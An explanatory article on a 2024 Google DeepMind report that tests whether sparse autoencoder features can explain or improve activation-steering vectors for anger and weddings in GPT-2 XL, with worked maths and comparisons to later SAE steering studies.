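# Google DeepMind's 2024 test of steering GPT-2 XL with sparse autoencoder features

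## What did Conmy and Nanda test, and how did they measure success?

"Activation Steering with SAEs" is a short research report by Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, one of several in Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (April 2024). It is a work of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out what computations a neural network performs by studying its insides. Conmy and Nanda worked with GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Other researchers had already made this model write angrily, or write about weddings, by adding a vector to its internal activations while it ran. Conmy and Nanda tested whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that splits activations into recognisable pieces called features, could explain what those vectors contained or produce better ones. A single anger feature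 steered the model better than the whole anger vector, but the results for the wedding vector were mixed.

The update collects work that the Google DeepMind team said "didn't meet our bar for a full paper". In the accompanying summary post, the team asked readers to treat each piece like "an interesting idea shared by a colleague at a lab meeting" and expected to be wrong about at least some of it. Later *GDM Interp Progress Updates* include one with negative results for SAEs.

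Conmy and Nanda gave two reasons for choosing steering. First, interpretability had few practical uses, in contrast to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, and tests for dangerous capabilities. Second, the more ambitious goal of finding features that matter for safety looked out of reach in the small base models they were studying, which had learned to continue text but had not been trained as assistants. Steering was a practical use that already worked on GPT-2 XL, and there was early evidence that it could influence safety-relevant behaviour such as sycophancy.

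Steering was also a harder test of SAEs. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, but a feature can look meaningful in those texts even if the model doesn't use it. If adding the feature changes the output in the way researchers would expect from its name, that is some evidence that the model uses it. Before running the experiments, Conmy and Nanda had thought it much more likely that SAEs were only finding clusters in the data, or directions that map directly onto output words.

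### Adding a vector to the residual stream

GPT-2 XL processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and holds a vector of 1,600 numbers at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and each of the model's 48 layers takes the stream as input, computes something and adds the result back in. If a researcher adds a vector to the stream before layer 20, it feeds into that layer and stays in the stream for later layers unless some layer's output cancels it.

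Adding such a vector is activation steering. The baseline for the 2024 test comes from Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. Their method needs no training, only one pair of contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". The researcher runs the model on each prompt, records the residual stream before a chosen layer, and subtracts one record from the other. Then, while the model is processing some unrelated prompt, the researcher adds the difference at the same layer, multiplied by a coefficient $c$. At token position $t$ the stream becomes

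$$\mathbf{h}'_t = \mathbf{h}_t + c\,(\mathbf{h}^{+}_t - \mathbf{h}^{-}_t)$$

where $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the stream for the user's prompt and $\mathbf{h}^{+}_t$ and $\mathbf{h}^{-}_t$ are the streams for the positive and negative prompts of the pair. So the "steering vector" is really a short list of vectors, one for each position in the pair. They go in at the front of the user's prompt, and later positions feel them only indirectly, when the model's attention layers carry information forward.

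Subtracting position by position requires two prompts with the same number of tokens. "Love" is one token, but GPT-2 splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate", so the shorter prompt is padded with a space on the right. At the padded position, the steering vector is what the model computes for the space minus what it computes for "ate", neither of which necessarily has much to do with love. Both prompts begin with the same start-of-text marker, so the difference at the first position is zero.

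Turner and colleagues found that adding the positive prompt's activations worked less well without the subtraction. With a wedding vector added at its best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2 XL's completions contained a wedding word, against about 2% without steering. At coefficient 10, the anger vector is nearly ten times as long as the model's own activations, yet the model surprisingly still writes English. Size alone does not explain the effect, because random vectors of similar size did not make the text angry, and they disturbed next-token predictions more than the anger vector did.

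### Splitting an activation into features

An activation in GPT-2 XL is a list of 1,600 numbers, and a reader can't tell what it represents by looking at them. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used SAEs to interpret activations in a one-layer model. Their premise is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which is possible if each concept has its own direction and only a few concepts are present at once. Interpreting an activation therefore requires a large dictionary of directions and a way to write the activation as a sum of a few of them.

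An SAE learns both. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper from the same team in the same month, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a long list of feature activations, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation of $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

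$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \cdots$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature is either off or present in a positive amount $f_i$. Each column $\mathbf{d}_i$ of the decoder matrix is one feature, a vector of length 1 in the residual stream. The two $\mathbf{b}$ terms are constant offsets. The output $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the SAE reconstruction, and the difference $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction error.

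Training minimises the squared length of that error plus a penalty, $\lambda \sum_i f_i$, on the total amount of feature activation. The penalty keeps most features off, but it also makes SAEs systematically underestimate feature amounts, an effect called shrinkage. For example, suppose there is only one feature, its true amount is 1, and $\lambda = 1$. The SAE then minimises $(1-f)^2 + f$, which is smallest at $f = 1/2$, half the true amount. The effect is less extreme in real SAEs trained with this penalty.

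For a steering vector, one can run the SAE on the activations from both prompts and subtract the two reconstructions. The constant offset cancels and leaves

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{+} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{-} = \sum_i \big(f_i(\mathbf{x}^{+}) - f_i(\mathbf{x}^{-})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

which is a list of features with signed amounts. A feature that is equally active on both prompts drops out.

There are two ways to edit a model with such a list. The first is to replace the original with the reconstruction, which loses anything the SAE failed to capture. The second is to subtract only the unwanted features from the original, which keeps what the SAE missed. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses the second method for this reason, in experiments that include GPT-2. Conmy and Nanda tried versions of both.

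### How good were the autoencoders?

Conmy and Nanda trained SAEs on GPT-2 XL's residual stream at several layers. Each SAE had 131,072 features, about 82 for every dimension of the stream. Their L0, the average number of features active on a token, was around 60. Bricken and colleagues had recommended 10 to 20 for a one-layer model, but Conmy and Nanda thought a higher L0 was reasonable because GPT-2 XL is far more complex.

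Most of the features were dead, meaning that they never activated on any input, which left fewer than 65,536 live features. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that ordinary training does not revive a dead feature because its encoder weights receive zero gradient. Later SAEs have often had far fewer dead features. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025), residual-stream SAEs with an L0 of 64 had between 0.02% and about 19% dead features, depending on the layer and dictionary size. Conmy and Nanda did not consider their own SAE particularly high-quality.

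Researchers can test how much information an SAE loses by replacing the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions and letting the remaining layers run. They then measure the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For the SAE in the anger experiment, this replacement raised the loss from 2.88 to 3.06, which is equivalent to going from about 18 equally likely next tokens to about 21.

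The authors also reported "loss recovered" of around 97.5%. This figure compares the damage from splicing with the damage from zero ablation, which means replacing the activation with zeros:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{normal}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

Conmy and Nanda gave the zero-ablation loss only as greater than 10, but it can be calculated from their other numbers. The SAE adds $3.06 - 2.88 = 0.18$ to the loss. If that is 2.5% of the increase from zero ablation, the full increase is $0.18 / 0.025 = 7.2$, and the zero-ablation loss is $2.88 + 7.2 \approx 10.1$.

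A model that guessed uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, so zeroing the residual stream destroys nearly all of the model's ability to predict text. Almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison, and the team made a similar complaint about the metric elsewhere in the update. The 0.18 rise in loss is more informative, but it is only an average over ordinary text. A reconstruction that raises the average loss only slightly could still drop whatever makes a particular steering vector work.

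### Two measurements and a trade-off

A steering vector can fail by having no effect or by breaking the model. Conmy and Nanda found no comparison in earlier steering work that they could apply directly, so they chose one simple measurement for each kind of failure.

P(Successful Rollout) is the share of generated texts, or rollouts, that contain at least one word from a target list. For weddings, Conmy and Nanda reused the list from Turner and colleagues: "wedding", "weddings", "wed", "marry", "married", "marriage", "bride", "groom" and "honeymoon". For anger, they built a list with two language-processing libraries and filtered it by hand. They also kept Turner and colleagues' sampling settings, which limit GPT-2 XL to its most probable next tokens and penalise tokens it has already used.

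Spliced LLM Loss is the model's average cross-entropy loss on pretraining text while the steering vector is in place. Conmy and Nanda had the model predict existing text rather than generate its own because a broken model might repeat one token endlessly, assigning it a high probability each time, and its loss on that output would be very low.

They also left out predictions made directly from a steered position. For example, if they add the vector at tokens 4, 5 and 6, the model predicts token 7 from position 6, which the vector has altered. So they start counting with the prediction for token 8, the first one made from a later position where the vector wasn't added.

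Raising the coefficient usually increases both success and damage, up to a point. One coefficient therefore says little about a vector. Nor is it fair to give two vectors the same coefficient and compare them, because a feature direction has length 1 while an original steering vector has a length comparable to that of the residual stream. Conmy and Nanda instead ran each vector at many coefficients and plotted success against loss. The best available trade-offs form the vector's Pareto frontier. The numbers in this table are invented, to show how the comparison works:

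| Setting (invented) | Vector A: success | Vector A: loss | Vector B: success | Vector B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 2.90 | 40% | 2.90 |
| Medium | 55% | 2.96 | 65% | 2.95 |
| High | 60% | 3.20 | 75% | 3.15 |
| Very high | 45% | 3.90 | 50% | 3.80 |

The "very high" setting is off the frontier for both vectors, since "high" gives more success for less damage. For each of A's other three settings, some setting of B has more success at no greater loss. B is therefore a Pareto improvement on A, and is the better choice however the user weighs success against damage. If the two frontiers crossed, the choice would depend on how much damage the user would accept. The anger comparison showed a Pareto improvement, as in the table, but the frontiers crossed in one of the wedding comparisons.

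### What the measurements miss

The word lists are a crude measure. One steered rollout in the anger experiment begins "I think you're a fool" and continues similarly, but it counted as a failure because it contained no word on the list. Conmy and Nanda called it a likely false negative. False positives are also possible, since a text about a groom who looks after horses would count as a wedding text. Because one listed word is enough, a passing mention counts as much as a whole paragraph about a bride.

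Counting words was a defensible choice at the time. Turner's team had tried having an older language model, text-davinci-003, rate how much each completion was about weddings, but the ratings often seemed bad to them. Larger comparisons now usually use language models as judges. For example, *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, has a language model score long generated texts.

Misses of this kind may affect some vectors more than others, which would skew comparisons between them. A vector that pushes the model toward a few stock insults will score well against a list of insults, while one that produces more varied hostility could score lower even though its output reads as angrier.

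Averaging the loss over a long text can also obscure damage near the start. Conmy and Nanda used passages of 1,024 tokens, the longest that GPT-2 XL can take. With a vector at tokens 4 to 6, the average covers 1,017 predictions. Suppose steering raises the loss by 1.0 on the first 20 predictions and has no effect afterwards. The average would rise by about 0.02, which is hardly visible on a plot, but a person reading a 40-token completion would find half of it damaged.

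In 2023, Turner and colleagues warned that averaging over a long passage could hide the damage a vector does, because the vector never touched most positions, and so make their method look better than it should. They split documents into sentences before measuring. The 2024 test averaged over long passages for every vector, so the averaging may well not have changed their ranking. But a small gap in average loss could reflect a large one in a text's opening lines, which are the lines scored using the word lists.

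Spliced LLM Loss is a single average over general text, so it also can't distinguish damage to the model from successful steering. A vector that makes wedding words more likely must make other words less likely, which can raise the loss on text unrelated to weddings even if the model is otherwise intact. Turner and colleagues had separated the two effects by measuring perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on related and unrelated text separately. With one mild wedding vector, perplexity fell to 0.875 times its normal value on wedding text and was 0.994 times normal on other text. When one of the wedding results puzzled Conmy and Nanda, they offered a limitation of their Pareto metric as one possible explanation.

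## Did one anger feature steer better than the original anger vector?

On the two measurements Conmy and Nanda used, a single SAE feature gave better trade-offs between angry text and damage to the model than the original anger vector it came from. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the SAE, because the two versions also edited different token positions.

### The original recipe

Turner and colleagues built their anger vector from the prompts "Anger" and "Calm". GPT-2 splits these words into "An" + "ger" and "Ca" + "lm", so the prompts match in length without padding. They took the difference before layer 20 and added it, with a coefficient of 10, while the model was processing "I think you're". This table shows which tokens of that prompt each version edits:

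| Token | Original vector | SAE version |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | zero | none |
| "I" | 10 × ("An" − "Ca") | none |
| " think" | 10 × ("ger" − "lm") | coefficient × anger feature |
| " you" | none | none |
| "'re" | none | none |

Subtracting one prompt from another captures every difference between them, not only the emotion. Turner and colleagues found that " anger" minus "calm", in lower case, had little effect, and they ruled out the vector being too short as the reason. When they added the difference between the words' raw embeddings before layer 20, the text did not become noticeably angrier. So the first twenty layers must compute much of what makes the vector work, but subtracting the prompts doesn't show what that is.

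### Picking out one feature

For the SAE version, Conmy and Nanda ran the model on the same "Anger" prompt but didn't use "Calm". They applied their layer-20 SAE to the activation at "ger". The model has already read "An" by that position, so the activation can represent the whole word.

The researchers took the most active feature, which made up 16% of the summed feature activation on that token. If about 60 features were active, as on an average token, an even share would have been under 2%. The anger feature therefore stood out, although other features made up the remaining 84%.

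They then checked its meaning in two ways. One was to read the texts on which the feature is most active. The other was direct logit attribution, which multiplies the feature by the model's output matrix:

$$\text{scores} = \mathbf{W}_U\,\mathbf{d}$$

Here $\mathbf{d}$ is the feature and $\mathbf{W}_U$ is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into one score for each possible next token. The feature would promote the high-scoring tokens if it went straight to the output. Both checks clearly pointed to anger. But the calculation skips layers 20 to 47, so the result is only a prediction of the feature's effect in the running model.

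To test that prediction, Conmy and Nanda added the feature at " think" at many strengths and plotted the results alongside those of the original vector. The feature was a Pareto improvement over the vector. They described their steering results as among the first cases in which SAEs had helped control a language model better.

A single anger feature could plausibly steer better than the original vector because the vector also includes other differences between "Anger" and "Calm", such as information about the word fragments themselves. Those differences can disturb the model's predictions without making the text angrier.

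### Why "10×" means two different things

Because the feature has length 1, a coefficient of 10 would produce a far smaller steering vector than it would with the original anger vector. Conmy and Nanda therefore expressed the feature's strength as a multiple of its activation on "ger".

That activation can be worked out from their most successful setting, where the added vector had a length of 820. They described this as just over 30 times the feature's normal amount:

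$$820 / 30 \approx 27$$

For the feature, "10×" means adding a vector of length about 270, and the 820 setting is three times stronger. From the same figure, the total feature activation on "ger" is about $27 / 0.16 \approx 170$.

Even with this correction, the two 10× settings add vectors of different lengths. According to a footnote in the Google DeepMind update, the original vector is slightly longer because of shrinkage. Even without shrinkage, it would probably be longer because it contains other components. The mismatch doesn't undermine the result, because the comparison covers a range of strengths for each vector.

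Larger coefficients eventually stop helping, probably in part because GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each attention or MLP block reads it. Suppose the stream has length 1 and the added vector has length $c$ and points at right angles to it. After rescaling to length 1, the added vector's component is

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + c^2}}$$

This is 0.71 at $c = 1$, 0.95 at $c = 3$ and 0.995 at $c = 10$. By $c = 10$, the added vector has almost entirely replaced what later layers would have received at " think", so lengthening it further changes little. The tokens " you" and "'re" keep their own activations, which may help explain why the model can still write English.

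### The word list applied to four texts

Conmy and Nanda published the first four rollouts from the 820 setting, which they had picked because it produced the most anger-related words. All four texts begin with an insult:

| Rollout | What the model wrote | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls the reader an idiot, then complains about people who say that the law is the law and that anyone who dislikes it should leave the country | Success |
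| 2 | Calls the reader a fool and a child whose parents have done nothing wrong | Failure |
| 3 | Calls the reader an idiot, then tells a story about a package with a letter inside | Success |
| 4 | Uses two obscene insults, then describes going to read a book of essays about stupidity | Success |

Three of the four count as successes, and the second is the likely false negative mentioned earlier.

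Of the three successes, the first stays hostile for several sentences, but the third drops the subject after one insult. "I think you're" leads into a description of a person, so the score depends heavily on how the model completes that phrase and much less on the tone of what follows.

Conmy and Nanda judged the texts coherent. The second text repeats a sentence word for word, which could be a sign of damage, but GPT-2 XL also repeats itself without steering.

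### Does the model use the feature?

Conmy and Nanda took their steering results as evidence that SAEs can find "causally meaningful intermediate variables", not just clusters in the data or directions that map straight onto output words. Such variables are quantities that the model computes partway through and uses in later layers.

The anger result counts against the first alternative. Adding the feature produced insults, which should not happen if the feature only marked a group of similar texts and the model didn't use it.

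The second alternative is harder to rule out. At " think", a vector in the residual stream can directly change only the prediction of the next token, which the prompt already fixes as " you". To change the word after "'re", attention in layer 20 or later must carry information forward from the edited position, so later layers do respond to the feature. But some attention heads copy information between positions, and they might be copying a direction that only represents angry words.

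The SAE version also changed the direction, dropped the "Calm" prompt and stopped editing "I" all at once, which weakens the claim that the feature is *better* than the original vector. The position of an edit can matter. When Turner and colleagues added a wedding vector at the front, middle or end of a prompt, the completions averaged 0.70, 0.81 and 0.87 wedding words respectively. A useful control would add the original "ger" minus "lm" difference only at " think". If that steered as well as the feature, the gain would have come from leaving "I" unedited.

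The result also comes from one concept and one prompt, though Conmy later helped test anger steering on another model, Gemma, in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024).

### What a random control would add

Conmy and Nanda reported no random-direction control for the anger feature. Elsewhere in the Google DeepMind update, Lewis Smith found that a dictionary of random directions rebuilt activations very poorly, but he did not measure how well it could steer.

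Turner and colleagues tried random vectors as a control. A stricter control would be to train an SAE with random directions and choose its best anger feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built SAEs of this kind for newer models in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In one test, they replaced some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.72, SAEs with directions held near random starting points scored 0.73, and SAEs with completely fixed random directions still scored 0.57 to 0.62.

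Successful editing is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own variables. These figures don't carry over directly to the anger test, however, because the edits could use many features together. "Near random" was also a loose constraint. Each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction unrelated to its starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

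A single feature would match the anger direction much less closely by chance. Among 65,536 evenly spread random directions in 1,600 dimensions, the one closest to a given anger direction would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.11. At length 820, that random direction would still add $820 \times 0.11 \approx 90$ units along the anger direction, over three times the feature's normal activation. It would add far more in irrelevant directions, so it would probably do more damage than the feature. Testing random directions as a control would show how much of the feature's advantage remains at such extreme strengths.

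*Finding Features in Transformers*, a preliminary research update, compares directions at smaller strengths by moving activations in an early layer and measuring the change near the end of the model. Directions built from the average difference between two sets of prompts, such as English and Mandarin, had an effect at much smaller sizes than SAE features. In most cases, SAE features behaved like random directions. The update presents this as evidence that SAEs don't find the features a model actually uses to compute.

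Both results can be true because the perturbation test measures how much later activations change, not whether the text becomes angry, and the anger rollouts used 30 times the feature's normal amount. A direction that only partly overlaps with the model's anger variable could have little effect in small amounts but produce insults in very large ones. The anger experiment is good evidence that the feature can cause angry text, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses that exact direction.

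The choice of SAE may matter too. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that feature directions from SAEs with a lower L0 had more influence on the model's output. An anger feature from a sparser SAE might therefore have had a different effect.

### Was the strongest feature the right one to take?

Conmy and Nanda chose their feature by how active it was on the word "Anger", but a feature's activity on the input need not predict its effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) showed this on two Gemma 2 models in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. When they amplified a feature that was strongly active on the word "primary", the model eventually output "school" over and over, as if the previous word were "primary". Another feature promoted forms of the word "hair", and amplifying it to a suitable strength produced fluent text about a girl's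 hair.

Arad and colleagues scored features on how well they detected input and how strongly they affected output, and found that few did well on both. Features in the first half of the network mostly detected input and had little of the expected effect on output, while strong output effects appeared mainly in the last third. Layer 20 is about 42% of the way through GPT-2 XL, so if the model follows the same pattern, the strongest feature on "ger" could easily have been a detector for the word "anger" that was useless for steering. Checking which words the feature promoted gave some protection against this.

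*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, using only the few features whose activations correlate most strongly with a behaviour did not give the best steering. SAEs often split one concept among several similar features, and some lower-ranked ones steered about as well as the top few. Conmy and Nanda's anger result is for one feature, so a neighbouring feature, or several together, might have done better still.

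## Why was the wedding vector harder to rebuild from features?

The anger feature came from one token of a one-word prompt. The wedding vector is the difference between two whole sentences, "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly", so it also carries their grammar and wording. Conmy and Nanda could name most of the features in it, but a vector built from a selection of those features steered much worse than the original. Removing two irrelevant features from the original vector did help.

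### Two sentences that don't line up

The negative sentence has two more tokens than the positive one, so Turner and colleagues pad the positive one with two spaces, which gives this alignment:

| Position | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | start marker |
| 1 | "I" | "I" |
| 2 | " talk" | " do" |
| 3 | " about" | " not" |
| 4 | " weddings" | " talk" |
| 5 | " constantly" | " about" |
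| 6 | space | " weddings" |
| 7 | space | " constantly" |

The differences at positions 0 and 1 are exactly zero, because GPT-2 XL processes text from left to right and both sentences begin with the same two tokens. From position 2 onwards, the subtraction compares unrelated words. The vector adds wedding activations at position 4 and subtracts a similar set at position 6.

Conmy and Nanda listed the features with the largest positive amounts after this subtraction. At " weddings" they found two wedding features, with amounts of 63 and 37. At " talk" a feature for that single word had an amount of 56, and at the padding a feature for spaces had an amount of 64. Each feature direction has length 1, so each amount is also the length of that feature's contribution to the vector.

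Many of the features were near-duplicates. A third wedding feature (14) responded to the word split into "Wed" and "dings", three features responded to spaces or to the position after "talking", and two responded to phrases like "talking about". Others were very low-level, such as those for plurals and the ending "-ly", and Conmy and Nanda thought such features were probably less helpful for steering. The three wedding features make up 26% of the listed amounts, which total about 440, and the three for spaces or position make up 21%.

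The list leaves out dense features, which activate on more than half of all tokens. These were large on both sentences but nearly cancelled when one was subtracted from the other, leaving amounts below 5. A commenter on the update suspected that this cancellation is why steering vectors need a subtraction, and pointed to a method called mean-centring from *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023). Mean-centring averages a model's activations over texts of one kind and subtracts its average activation on general text. For GPT-2 XL, Jorgensen and colleagues looked up the tokens that each vector matched best. Without the subtraction, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories all gave the same five words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". With it, the fantasy vector gave words like "enchanted" and the sports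 vector gave words like "victorious".

### Seven hand-picked features

Conmy and Nanda first tried to rebuild the vector by running the SAE on the positive sentence and keeping only seven features. Four were at the token " weddings" (the three wedding features and one for "talking about"), and three were at " constantly" (two for that word and its synonyms, and the other "talking about" feature). They tried the resulting vector at many strengths, but the original vector Pareto dominated it.

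The strongest setting used over 30 times the normal amounts. At that strength, the largest wedding feature alone has a length of about $63 \times 30 \approx 1{,}900$, more than twice the length of the anger vector at its most successful setting.

This doesn't show that wedding features are bad at steering. The rebuilt vector dropped the reconstruction error, the features for " talk" and " about", and everything that the original subtracts, all at once. It also kept features for "constantly", which have nothing to do with weddings. The closest equivalent of the anger experiment would be to add the largest wedding feature alone, at one position, but Conmy and Nanda did not report doing so. (Conmy later helped test wedding steering on Gemma.)

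### Subtracting two reconstructions

Conmy and Nanda next checked whether the SAE was losing something essential. They kept every feature and subtracted the SAE reconstruction of the negative sentence from that of the positive one, so the resulting vector lacked only the reconstruction errors. It performed notably worse than the original at medium steering strengths and slightly better at small and large ones. The features therefore seem to hold much but not all of what makes the vector work.

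One possible reason is that subtraction can make the SAE's errors relatively larger. Suppose two activations each have length 10, and the SAE misses a part of length 3 in each, an error of 30%. If the activations have much in common, their difference, the steering vector, might have a length of only 6. But if the two errors point in unrelated directions, their difference has length $\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2} \approx 4.2$, which is an error of 70% in the steering vector.

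Shrinkage could also distort the mixture of features. If it subtracts 5 from every amount, amounts of 60 and 10 become 55 and 5, and their ratio changes from 6:1 to 11:1. A larger coefficient makes up for the lost length but can't restore the ratio. Conmy and Nanda did not test either explanation.

### Why did features from the negative sentence matter?

Conmy and Nanda then removed as much as they could from this vector to find out which features it needed. They narrowed the important ones down to the last three positions, where the negative sentence reads " about weddings constantly", and to features that were among the ten largest on either sentence at a position. (Their notation pairs those words with " weddings", " constantly" and a space. That is an offset of one token, although the sentences differ by two. On either count, the final position is a space minus " constantly".)

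Conmy and Nanda's baseline used only features from the positive sentence's top ten. Including the top three or five features that were active on the negative sentence but not on the positive one improved the vector drastically. The first three seemed to represent recognisable properties of the subtracted word " constantly". Conmy and Nanda did not know why subtracting them made such a difference. They suggested that the features might affect the model unexpectedly, or that the Pareto measurements might be limited.

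The misalignment may also explain the difficulty, though Conmy and Nanda did not propose this. The original vector adds " constantly" at one position and subtracts it at a later one. If attention heads read from both positions, the two contributions may roughly cancel. A vector built only from the positive sentence's features keeps the addition but loses most of the subtraction, so it might push the model towards "constantly" as well as towards weddings.

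The problem with this explanation is that the vector also adds " weddings" and later subtracts it, yet still makes the model write about weddings. For the explanation to hold, subtracting the wedding activations would have to have less effect than adding them. That is plausible, since Turner's team had noticed that a wedding vector at layer 16 had an effect in only one direction. A simple way to check the explanation would be to count how often "constantly" appears in the steered texts with and without the three extra features.

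### Removing the spaces

The successful edit didn't rely on a reconstruction at all. Conmy and Nanda took the original vector and projected out two of the space features, which means removing whatever part of the vector points along those directions. They described this only in words, but the standard formula for a vector $\mathbf{v}$ and a feature $\mathbf{d}$ of length 1 is

$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - (\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{d}$$

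For two features at right angles, both components come off:

$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - (\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{d}_1)\,\mathbf{d}_1 - (\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{d}_2)\,\mathbf{d}_2$$

Two space features may well overlap, and this formula would then count the shared part twice. The usual fix is to replace $\mathbf{d}_2$ with the part of it perpendicular to $\mathbf{d}_1$, rescaled to length 1.

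Projection uses only the direction of a feature and ignores the amount that the encoder reports, so shrinkage doesn't affect it.

The edited vector gave better trade-offs than the original. In one of the published texts, the narrator tells a friend, a wedding photographer, that they want to take her picture "on your wedding day". In the one failure Conmy and Nanda printed, the conversation is about a friend's messy hair.

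The space features were there only because of the padding. Two sentences with the same number of tokens would not have needed padding, but Conmy and Nanda did not compare their edited vector with one made from such a pair. The SAE helped them find a real flaw in the vector, but choosing a negative sentence of matching length might have fixed it just as well.

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues later tested a similar edit on two larger models in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026). They trained small SAEs directly on differences between activations, found directions that worked against a steering vector's intended effect, and projected one of them out with the same formula. In both models, this clearly strengthened the effect at the earlier of two layers but made little difference at the later one.

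### Can an SAE read a steering vector directly?

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, looked for general reasons why such reconstructions fail. They passed finished steering vectors through an SAE as if they were ordinary activations. Their main example was a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They identified two problems.

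One is that steering vectors are unlike anything in the SAE's training data. They are much shorter than ordinary activations, so the constant bias in the encoder can outweigh the vector itself. To show this, Mayne and colleagues gave the SAE a vector of zeros. It contains no features, so a faithful decomposition would be empty. Instead, the SAE returned almost the same list as for the corrigibility vector:

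| Feature | Amount in corrigibility vector | Amount in zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Features 4888 and 15603 also ranked highest for the vectors of six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. A researcher who interpreted these lists of top features would mostly be describing the SAE's bias.

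Making the steering vector longer doesn't solve the problem, because scaling can't restore components that subtraction has removed. Ordinary activations have some components in common whatever the text is about. Suppose these components contribute −90 to a feature's score, and the encoder has learned a bias of +90 to balance them. Subtracting one activation from another to make the steering vector removes the −90, but the encoder still adds +90.

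SAEs also cannot give features negative coefficients. Of the features active on either the positive or the negative corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones. A steering vector should have a negative coefficient for each of these, but the SAE can only set it to zero.

It may also report a different feature that isn't really there. Mayne and colleagues found this with features 14004 and 3517, whose directions have a cosine similarity of −0.82. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the negative prompts, while 3517 was rarely active on either kind. Suppose that the steering vector is exactly $-10\,\mathbf{d}_{14004}$, and that a simplified encoder measures how far the vector extends along each feature and replaces negative results with zero:

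$$\mathbf{d}_{14004}\cdot(-10\,\mathbf{d}_{14004}) = -10 \;\rightarrow\; 0$$

$$\mathbf{d}_{3517}\cdot(-10\,\mathbf{d}_{14004}) = -10 \times (-0.82) = 8.2$$

The encoder assigns an activation of 8.2 to feature 3517 and 0 to feature 14004. The reconstruction, $8.2\,\mathbf{d}_{3517}$, differs from the original by a vector of length 5.7, and its label is also wrong.

Mayne and colleagues proposed running the SAE on the activations from each prompt separately and then subtracting the resulting feature amounts. The SAE then receives only ordinary activations, and the subtraction can produce negative amounts. They planned to test this in future work, but Conmy and Nanda had already done much the same thing with the wedding sentences seven months earlier, and their vector was still worse than the original at medium strengths. Neither problem can explain that weaker performance. A more plausible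 explanation is that two reconstructions introduce two sets of errors, a drawback Mayne and colleagues mentioned.

The lack of negative amounts is more consistent with the results for the seven-feature vector, which contained only positive amounts. It is also consistent with the large gain from adding features of the negative sentence. The bias problem doesn't apply even to the seven-feature vector, because the SAE's input was an ordinary activation from the positive sentence.

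Mayne and colleagues suggested that their findings might explain the irrelevant features Conmy and Nanda saw. Their suggestion may rely on a general sentence in the 2024 methods, which describes passing steering vectors through the SAE. The accounts of the individual wedding experiments instead describe running the SAE on each sentence's activations. The space features came from padding, which had put spaces into the vector, rather than from the encoder's bias, and removing them improved the vector.

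### A similar failure with task vectors

Dmitrii Kharlapenko and colleagues, mentored by Nanda and Conmy, had a similar difficulty in *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning* (2024). They studied task vectors, which form when a model reads a few examples of a task, such as "hot → cold, big → small". To get a task vector, they average the activations at the arrows over many prompts. Adding this average to a prompt without examples can make the model do the task anyway.

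In Phi-3 Mini, replacing a task vector with its SAE reconstruction made its effect much weaker, and for English-to-Spanish translation the effect almost disappeared. The reconstruction contained features related to the tasks, but in some cases about 30 dense features ranked above them. In the wedding vector, subtracting the negative sentence had nearly cancelled the dense features, but ordinary task vectors involve no such subtraction.

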